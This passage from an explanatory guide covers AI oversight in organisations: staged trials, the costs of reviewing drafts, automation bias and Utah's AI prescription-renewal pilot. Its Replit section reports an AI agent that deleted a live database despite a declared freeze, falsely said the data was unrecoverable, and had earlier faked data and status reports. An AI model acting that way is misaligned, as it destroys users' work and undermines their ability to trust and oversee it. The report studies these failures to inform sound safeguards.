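The July 2025 Replit case mentioned earlier shows how much these limits matter. Replit sells an AI agent that builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with it. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. According to SaaStr, he had warned it eleven times in capital letters.

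During the freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the app's live production database, which contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but a backup existed and he restored it. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report, he described the app as a demonstration, though the data was real, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Fortune (2025) quotes his response: "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

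To build and test the app, the agent needed a database it could safely damage. But at the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that could change test data could also destroy live data.

| | What the work needed | What the agent had | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Tools to write code and alter test data, and a way to discuss plans without using them | The tools, but no mode for planning only | It announced a planning-only mode |
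| Permissions | Write access to a test database | Write access to the live database | It separated the databases, and the agent can no longer modify the live one |
| Autonomy | Freedom to experiment on test data, with approval for changes to live data | The ability to run a destructive command on live data without approval | Changes to the live database's structure wait until the user approves them at publication |

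Replit's documentation describes the current arrangement and adds that, for most apps, the agent can inspect live data through a read-only copy. Users can also try a change on a temporary copy of the live app before they approve it. These measures would have blocked the command that Lemkin described, but a user can still approve a change that deletes data. SaaStr also doubted that a planning-only mode would enforce a freeze.

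No report of the case mentions the agent reading a stranger's text. The agent had only two of Meta's three properties, access to live data and the ability to change it, so it could have satisfied the Rule of Two and still deleted the database. The case also involved a loss of separation of duties, because Lemkin was relying on the same agent to build the app, report whether it worked and tell him whether he could recover the data. According to heise, the agent had earlier covered up faults with invented data and a report that almost everything was working. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion.

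### What narrow access costs

Replit's safeguards make some work slower. Publishing a change can briefly take an app offline, and developers have to move some database features by hand because the process doesn't copy them. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a discussion on Replit's user forum, one person accepted the reasons for separate databases but found the separation "a little annoying" during active development. Others replied with ways to reconnect the two. An institution should expect busy staff to look for similar workarounds and ensure that only an administrator can widen a system's access.

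Approval requests also take time. If the assistant handles 40 complaints a day and must ask before opening each of three records, an officer receives 120 requests a day. Meta acknowledges that some useful background work will be hard to do under its rule because interrupting a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

Limiting an assistant's access to records can also make a task fail in a way that is hard to see. An assistant that cannot open a repair history may write that the council has no record of any repairs. The software should stop and report that it could not open the history, instead of letting the model write a reply without it.

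The office can avoid many of these drawbacks by limiting access to the case at hand. When a complaint arrives, the software could open the repair history for that address, keep every other file closed, and end the access once an officer has sent the reply. The officer would then have to review only the letter for each complaint. A small office may have to pay for the technical work to set this up, and if that costs more than the drafting would save, the office should leave complaints with its staff.

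## Weighing time saved against the cost of oversight

Before the housing office pays for that technical work, it needs to know how much staff time the assistant would save on complaint replies. The assistant may write a draft in seconds, but someone still has to open the case, read the draft and correct any mistakes. If nobody notices a mistake, someone has to deal with the tenant who received the reply. The office can add up the minutes staff would spend on these tasks and compare the total with the time officers would need without the assistant.

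### A calculation for complaint replies

The figures below continue the invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Replies a month | 1,000 |
| h | Minutes an officer takes to write a reply without AI | 12 |
| s | Minutes an officer takes to handle a reply with the assistant, before any review | 1 |
| f | Review rate: the share of drafts that a person checks | 1 (all of them) or 0.2 |
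| v | Minutes to check a draft | 5 |
| p | Share of the assistant's drafts that contain an error | 0.04 |
| d | Detection rate: the share of errors in checked drafts that the reviewer notices | 0.7 |
| c | Minutes to correct an error once the reviewer has noticed it | 10 |
| L | Loss from an error that reaches a tenant, in minutes | 200 or 1,000 |
| q | Share of officers' own replies that go out with an error | 0.02 |
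| F | Minutes of monitoring a month, however many replies there are | 1,500 |

The net gain over having officers write the replies, in minutes a month, is:

N × [h − s − fv − pfdc − p(1 − fd)L + qL] − F

Suppose that officers check every draft and that an error costs 200 minutes if it reaches a tenant. The terms in the square brackets, for an average reply, are then:

- **h − s:** The assistant saves 12 − 1 = 11 minutes of writing.
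- **fv:** Checking the draft takes 5 minutes.
- **pfdc:** The reviewer finds an error in 2.8 per cent of drafts (0.04 × 1 × 0.7). At 10 minutes each, corrections average 0.28 minutes a reply.
- **p(1 − fd)L:** The other 1.2 per cent go out wrong, at an average cost of 2.4 minutes a reply.
- **qL:** Officers writing unaided would have sent 2 per cent of replies with an error. The office avoids that cost, which averages 4 minutes a reply.

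The net saving is 11 − 5 − 0.28 − 2.4 + 4 = 7.32 minutes per reply, or 7,320 minutes a month for 1,000 replies. Subtracting 1,500 minutes of monitoring leaves 5,820 minutes, or 97 hours a month.

The office could also check a random fifth of the drafts.

| | Officers alone | Assistant, all drafts checked | Assistant, 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff minutes a month | 12,000 | 7,780 | 3,556 |
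| Replies sent with an error | 20 | 12 | about 34 |
| Net gain if an error costs 200 minutes | – | 5,820 | 5,564 |
| Net gain if an error costs 1,000 minutes | – | 12,220 | −5,956 |

Checking 20 per cent of replies frees twice as many staff minutes but sends out almost three times as many wrong replies. A manager who looked only at staff time would choose it. If each error counts as 200 minutes, the extra time saved and the extra errors nearly cancel out. If each counts as 1,000 minutes, checking 20 per cent is much worse than not using the assistant.

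The two arrangements break even when one extra check saves as much time as it takes. A check takes 5 minutes plus an average of 0.28 minutes for corrections, and it has a 2.8 per cent chance of preventing an error. It saves time overall if 0.028 × L is more than 5.28, so L must be above about 189 minutes. The same threshold applies to every draft, so if the office picks drafts at random, it does best to check all of them when L is above that figure and none when L is below it. Checking a random fifth is never the best choice on these terms, although a sample has other uses.

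The result also depends on figures that few offices have. The gain of 12,220 minutes assumes that officers now send 20 wrong replies a month. If they send only 10, the gain falls to 2,220 minutes. An office can only guess at q if it has never checked its own letters as closely as it checks the assistant's drafts. The number of replies matters too, because monitoring takes the same time however many there are. If every draft is checked and each error uses up 200 minutes, an office that sends fewer than 205 replies a month would lose time by using the assistant.

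### What the calculation leaves out

The loss from an error, L, is the hardest figure to estimate. The office can count the hours it spends on a second complaint and convert any compensation into staff time. But if a reply wrongly tells a family that their damp flat needs no repair, the office has no sensible way to convert a child's asthma into staff time. An average also hides rare disasters among many trivial mistakes.

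One way to do this is to work backwards from the break-even point. Officers may not be able to say how much harm a wrong reply does, but they can probably say whether it is usually worse than losing three hours of staff time. For errors that the office would not accept however much time it saved, such as telling someone to ignore a smell of gas, it is better to set a separate condition and meet it before doing the calculation. Some economists would object that the office already puts an implicit price on such errors, since it tolerates some risk of them from its officers. That is a good reason to compare the assistant's rate of serious errors with the officers' rate, but it doesn't require the office to weigh those errors against time saved.

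The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The office saves time, while tenants receive any wrong replies. Suppose a second complaint takes 200 minutes to resolve, but only one in four tenants who receive a wrong reply complains again. An office that counted only its own staff time would put L at 50 and conclude that nobody needs to check the drafts. The tenants least likely to complain again, perhaps because they speak little English or are ill, would suffer most of the harm.

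Reviewers' hours are limited as well. Checking and correcting all 1,000 drafts takes 88 hours a month, and reviewers need to know enough about repairs to spot a wrong promise. If the office cuts a post because of the time saved, it may lose the person who would have done the checking. Complaints also come in bursts. A storm that brings 400 in one week creates 33 hours of checking on top of reviewers' other work. Reviewers who try to keep up will spend less than five minutes on each draft, and the detection rate would then fall when the office most needs it.

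### How much time people save

The first term of the formula, h − s, often comes from asking staff. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial that gave 20,000 UK government employees Microsoft's AI assistant for three months at the end of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82 per cent said they would not want to go back to working without it. The average comes from a survey with 7,115 responses, in which people chose a range from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the middle of each range and counted the highest as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work or compared it with that of similar staff without the assistant.

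The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). About 300 people kept diaries for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without the tool. If the answer to either question was no, the analysts counted the time as a loss.

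| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment corrects a mistake in many estimates of time saved. If nobody would have done a task without AI, h is zero for that task, however long it would have taken by hand. The adjustment may be too harsh, though, since an extra summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

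The department also watched six people work with Copilot and five work without it. Those with Copilot summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others, and did it more accurately. They finished emails only 13 seconds sooner. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while those without it scored 5. In Excel they were both slower and less accurate, although people had recorded large savings on data analysis in their diaries. With so few participants, differences in skill could explain much of this. The results are still a reason to time each task separately, because a manager can't learn anything about slides or spreadsheets from the average saving of 26 minutes a day.

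The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement. It did not make measuring productivity a main aim and collected little data on it, so the finding does not show that productivity stayed the same. It also warned against comparing its results with those of other departments, because their methods differed.

People can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed two trials in which experienced programmers listed their planned tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 per cent. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers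 had thought AI was speeding them up.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, using ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both results were consistent with no effect. METR considers the results unreliable because so many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had left tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the real saving is likely to be larger than measured. METR believes that AI sped up programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The first trial's figure of 19 per cent is therefore no guide to current tools,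 but the gap it found between programmers' estimates and the measured times is still useful.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia acted too early on an estimate of this kind. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying that its assessment had not considered everything relevant and that it still needed the roles. Both accounts could be true, since a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while demand grows by more than that. To justify cutting the jobs, the bank needed to know how much work was left for its staff, which the number of calls taken by the bot does not measure.

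### More drafts than people can check

When AI makes drafting faster, people tend to produce more drafts, and then there are too few people to check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another engineer normally reviews before it takes effect. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

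The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and the total number rose to 3.1 times its earlier level as more people contributed. The number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

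Human review also became thinner, with the share of pull requests that received any reviewer comment falling from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. In the formula, the review rate fell and the detection rate may have fallen with it, but the company's chosen measure of success covered only the increase in output.

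The researchers looked for a drop in quality and found none. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes were no more likely than new features to follow AI-written changes. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had never caught much. Or the harm may take longer to appear, since these measures do not capture faults that nobody has fixed or code that has become harder to maintain. Their results rule out only a sudden drop. The company had given its engineers unlimited use of AI tools and let them choose when to start, so its gains are probably larger than most organisations could expect.

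The housing office's calculation does not yet include the cost of those tools. Monthly spending per developer on one of them rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. An office that pays by use should convert the price of a draft into minutes and add it to s.

Using AI to review work may relieve people less than managers hope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported tiredness and shallow or skipped reviews as AI-written code increased. The study found no correlation between adopting AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the work, as the tests of models checking their own answers suggest.

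The same shortage appears across the software industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from simple autocompletion to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more changes to code. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more finished software. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise.

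Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two counted equally in a stage of production, even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only about 26 per cent while human effort stayed the same. The estimate comes from software, mostly in public projects, and may not hold for letters. The housing office can still apply the idea by counting resolved complaints as well as replies, because faster drafting will not speed up repairs if most complaints are waiting for a surveyor to visit.

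### What reviewers notice

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong draft because it came from a system that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested for it in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

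Physicians given only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given some flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, the difference between the groups' averages probably understates the effect of a flawed recommendation.

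The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also measured the quality of their answers rather than how often they detected errors, so its figures cannot go straight into the formula. But it is good evidence that training and professional knowledge do not protect people from convincing errors. If the housing office's reviewers noticed 40 per cent of errors instead of 70, and each missed error took up 1,000 minutes, the gain from checking every draft would fall from 12,220 minutes a month to 340.

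Approval records are a poor way to find out how many errors people notice. According to a figure cited by Resilient Cyber, users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Users should approve nearly all requests if nearly all are sensible, so a high rate doesn't show that they are careless. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 40 are harmful, and the user refuses 70. The approval rate is 93 per cent whether those 70 include all the harmful requests or none of them, so the detection rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

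Experienced users, who more often let this agent work without asking, interrupt about 9 per cent of its turns, while new users interrupt about 5 per cent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes trust building gradually, but adds that the product asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Some of the extra freedom may therefore come from users setting up the product as they always wanted it, rather than from growing trust. Interruptions work only if someone is watching, which is reasonable to expect of a programmer at a screen but less reasonable to expect of an officer with 1,000 letters a month.

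### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better systems can make their supervisors worse. In the factories, power stations and aircraft she wrote about, designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly under these conditions. They can't pay close attention for long to a process in which almost nothing goes wrong, and research she cited put the limit at about half an hour. To take over, they need skill and a current understanding of the process, which come from doing the work. When the system is reliable, they seldom do that work, but they still have to handle the unusual cases that need the most skill.

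She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also warned that a system's first supervisors can mislead managers, because they learned the job before the system arrived. In the housing office, an officer who has written hundreds of complaint replies will recognise a repair date that no contractor could meet. Someone who joined after the assistant was introduced and has only checked drafts might let it through. The office could therefore have a good detection rate for the first few years that its newer staff will be unable to maintain.

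Losing a skill is a problem only where people still need it to notice the system's errors or to take over when the system stops. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as quickly as their predecessors, but this rarely matters because calculators hardly ever get sums wrong. Knowing what the repairs policy requires, however, is a skill that staff still need.

Medicine provides some evidence of such a loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI fell to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced, and the researchers suggest that regular use of AI had made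 them less attentive or less skilled when they worked alone.

The observational study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the later months. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The fall may also reflect a habit of waiting for the AI to highlight something, which people could perhaps unlearn quickly. The study is a reason to measure how well staff work without AI, but it does not establish how much skill an office should expect to lose.

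### Making checks cheaper and better

Ordinary software can do part of the checking, so an office can read fewer drafts without simply trusting the assistant. The software can compare every address, date and sum of money in a draft with the repair record, and it doesn't get tired. Suppose this program catches half of the assistant's errors, and that maintaining it and correcting what it finds take 500 minutes a month. If each error loses the office 200 minutes, checking a random fifth of the remaining drafts by hand would now gain 8,532 minutes a month, compared with 5,820 for the original arrangement with full review. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the errors the program misses, such as a misunderstood complaint or a cold tone, are also harder for people to notice.

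Reviewers can also focus on the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 drafts mention safety, compensation or a deadline, and that these contain half of the 40 errors. Reviewers would catch 14 errors by checking those 200, compared with between five and six by checking 200 at random. At 200 minutes an error, the gain would be 7,160 minutes a month, and it would be larger if mistakes about safety do more harm than mistakes about bin collections. The office has to test the rule that selects these drafts, since a complaint can describe a danger without using any of the expected words.

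A small random sample of the other drafts is still worth checking, mainly for information. Someone who reads 50 of them carefully each month, with the repair records open, can see whether the error rate is changing and whether the selection rule is missing anything. The sample will not stop many errors, because the other 750 letters go out unread. The checker should have more than five minutes for each letter and should not know whether a colleague has already approved it.

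None of this measures the detection rate, because errors that everybody misses are never recorded. To measure it, the office can plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find. Airport security services do something similar when they project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of d is 70 per cent, but with so few errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. Several months of results would narrow this range. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, since a reviewer who spots a misspelt name may still miss a wrong deadline. Staff should know that the office plants errors, and the software must stop any letter containing one from reaching a tenant.

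Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which may help with the boredom that Bainbridge described, but they can't replace the experience of writing a reply from scratch. To maintain that experience, the office could give its officers 50 complaints a month to answer without AI. At 7.32 minutes a reply, this would take up about six hours of the time the assistant saves each month. It would also give the office current figures for how long officers take unaided (h) and how often they make mistakes (q), which it would otherwise have to guess. Nobody has established how much practice this kind of work requires, so the office should compare its reviewers' results on planted errors from year to year and give them more practice if the results get worse.

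## Testing a new task in stages

The calculation for complaint replies assumed that 4 per cent of the assistant's drafts would contain an error. The housing office can learn the real error rate for a new task only by trying the assistant on it, and it can arrange the trial so that early mistakes affect nobody. Sorting repair requests by urgency is a good example, because most mistakes would be minor but one could leave a family with a gas leak.

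### From old cases to live ones

The office can begin by giving the assistant several hundred old repair requests and comparing its choices with what surveyors later found at each property. This takes little effort, and staff can deliberately include rare dangers that might take years to turn up in a live trial. But old files leave out things that staff knew at the time, such as what a tenant said on the phone. The recorded decision may also be wrong, so someone should look at each disagreement before counting it against the assistant. If staff rewrite the assistant's instructions after seeing its mistakes, they need fresh cases for the next test, because the new instructions may work well only on the old ones.

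The next stage is a silent trial, in which the assistant sorts live requests but its results go into a log hidden from the officers sorting the queue. The trial shows how the assistant handles the real mix of requests, including photographs that won't open, messages in Polish and the rush after a storm. Because the officers decide without seeing the assistant's answers, their decisions are a fair comparison. The office saves no time at this stage, and someone has to review the cases where the assistant and the officers disagree. A silent trial also cannot test anything that depends on how people respond to the assistant, such as what a tenant would say if it asked whether a smell was stronger near the boiler.

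In the third stage, review before release, the assistant's decisions take effect once an officer approves them. The office can now see how long officers take to review decisions and what they change. Since reviewers miss some errors, the number of corrections is only a minimum count of the assistant's errors, and a good record at this stage is partly due to the officers' review.

The office can then let decisions take effect at once and have an officer check every one afterwards. This shows what the assistant does when nobody can stop a mistake first, but tenants live with each mistake until the check. The stage therefore suits tasks where people can undo mistakes in time. An officer who checks the queue every evening can easily lower the priority of a dripping tap that the assistant marked as urgent, but if it marked a gas leak as routine that morning, the check may come too late to prevent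 harm.

In the last stage, sampling, officers check only a share of the decisions. As with the complaint letters, a sample can track the overall error rate, but it seldom catches rare errors. Suppose the assistant makes one dangerous mistake a month and officers check a random tenth of its decisions. On average, ten months will pass before a dangerous mistake appears in the sample, and an officer still has to notice it.

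Few tasks need all five stages. An assistant that drafts newsletters for an editor could go straight from testing on past cases to review before release, and stay there. The office may also rule that some decisions should never go beyond that stage, however good the results.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the assistant sorts 250 requests without a mistake. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that makes occasional mistakes will sometimes have a clean run. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

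(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the answer is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system with an error rate above 1.2 per cent would complete 250 cases without a mistake less than one time in 20. The office can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1.2 per cent, but it has not shown that the rate is below 1 per cent. One mistake in the 250 cases would raise the upper limit from 1.2 to about 1.9 per cent. To bring it back to 1.2 per cent, the office would need about 395 cases in total, with no further mistakes.

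The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any mistake. If reviewers notice only 70 per cent of errors, 250 cases with no reported errors count as about 175, and the bound rises to 1.7 per cent. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If 250 tenants report the same broken lift, the office has tested the assistant on little more than one problem.

Small trials are least useful for tasks where harm is rare but grave. Suppose one repair request in 500 describes something that could kill someone. A trial of 1,000 requests will contain about two of these, and an assistant that marked every request as routine would still be right about 99.8 per cent of the time. To show that the assistant misses fewer than one dangerous request in 100, the office needs about 300 dangerous requests, all sorted correctly. That would take a trial of 150,000 requests, or more than seven years for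 a council that receives 20,000 a year.

The office could instead collect 300 dangerous requests from its own files and those of neighbouring councils. This makes the test feasible, but these requests are probably the clearer ones, because staff recognised and recorded them as dangerous. If the office cannot find enough realistic cases, it has not shown that the assistant can do this part of the task alone. Another three months of the same trial will hardly change that, so a person should keep reading any request that could involve danger.

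Results also lose value when the system or its users change. If the supplier updates the model after 1,250 clean cases, the office cannot add 250 more and claim a bound based on 1,500, because the earlier cases tested different software. Even when the FDA has approved changes to a medical device in advance, a hospital has to check how the new version performs on its own patients. One inexpensive check is to keep a random set of 300 past requests and run them again after each update. If no answers change, the update probably changes fewer than one answer in 100, and most of the earlier evidence still applies. If 20 answers change, staff should examine them and go back to reviewing decisions before release.

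A new group of users raises the same difficulty. If only 50 of the 1,250 clean requests were in Polish, the upper bound on the error rate for tenants who write in Polish is about 6 per cent, not 0.24 per cent. An office that extends the service to a district with many Polish speakers has much less evidence than the total of 1,250 suggests.

### What medicine asks of trainees

This standard may seem unfair to the assistant, since nobody requires a new housing officer to sort 300 dangerous requests perfectly before starting work. Hospitals have a similar problem with junior doctors, who must learn on real patients. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or handing one over to the next shift. Supervisors clear a trainee for each activity separately. On the usual scale, the trainee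 first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one available if needed, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee may therefore take blood alone but need a supervisor in the room to insert a chest drain.

Supervisors make these decisions after far fewer cases than the 3/n rule would require, because they already know a lot about the trainee, who has passed years of examinations. They also look for trainees who recognise their limits and call for help, since this protects patients in situations that nobody has tested. An AI system offers less reassurance on both points, given its uneven abilities and the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found, so the decision has to rely more on its test results. The complaint of unfairness is still partly right. If the office has good records of how often its officers miss a dangerous repair, it should compare the assistant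 with that rate rather than with perfection.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants a licensing system for clinical AI. He argued in *Health Affairs* that health care needs common standards for deciding when clinical AI is ready to practise, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. Utah officials are considering a version of the idea, which they outline in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing agency would continue to enforce the rules afterwards.

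Licensing would give small clinics evidence that they could never gather themselves. But a doctor's licence covers a wide range of work and relies on the doctor to stay within their competence. If regulators gave an AI system an equally broad licence, they would be treating success at some tasks as proof of ability at others. A licence that named each activity, and lapsed when the model changed substantially, would avoid this. It would also be much closer to entrustment than to a doctor's licence.

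### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has been testing an AI system on real patients in stages. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to handle requests for prescription renewals there. A 2024 state law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates an industry jointly suspend enforcement of particular rules for one company for a limited time. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, despite the word "draft" in its title.

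The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to a 6 May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

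A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. Finally, it either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor, which the agreement calls escalation. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

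| Phase | What doctors check | Extent in the signed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy | The first 250 patients |
| 2 | Every decision, afterwards | The next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Ongoing |

The three phases correspond to review before release, review afterwards and sampling. Doctronic's proposal cited a pre-launch study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. The study was weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care usually deals with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a medicine that someone has taken for months or years is still right for them.

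Accounts differ on the size of the first phase. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it at 250 patients, while *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy, puts it at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total, but the state has since amended it. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the approval of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

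Separate counts are an improvement because, under the original rule, blood pressure tablets could have made up most of the 250 cases, and blood thinners could have entered the second phase almost untested. But counting prescriptions instead of patients has a drawback. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one patient are not independent tests, because one mistake in the patient's medical history could affect them all.

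Even a perfect record would not rule out serious risks. With no errors among the 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24 per cent. A system that made a fatal mistake for one patient in 10,000 would have about an 88 per cent chance of making none among those 1,250.

### What the first results show

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. As TechTarget reported, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 per cent, and doctors considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate. Multiplying the percentages gives the overall picture:

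| Of every 100 requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 where the system recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| 28 where the system escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 |
| All 100 | 84.8 | 15.2 |

The system and the doctor disagreed on about 15 per cent of requests. In 8.7 per cent of requests, the doctor thought the system had been too cautious, which takes up a doctor's time and may delay the patient's medicine. In 6.5 per cent, the system would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. These cases matter more for safety, because from the second phase onwards the renewal would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw it.

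When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. By that measure, doubtful renewals fall from 6.5 to about 2.2 in every 100 requests. But this procedure could only raise the agreement rate, not lower it, because second doctors did not examine the renewals that the first doctor approved. They would probably have objected to some of them. Officials told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible, but it does not show that either the reviewers or the system were right.

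The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which benefits if the pilot succeeds. They also judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a recent fall, a doctor reading its notes might have had no reason to object. The state has since begun an independent review, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. A doctor had to authorise every renewal then, so this is evidence about the system and the doctors together. Doctronic had rated the disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to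 harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### The medical board's objection

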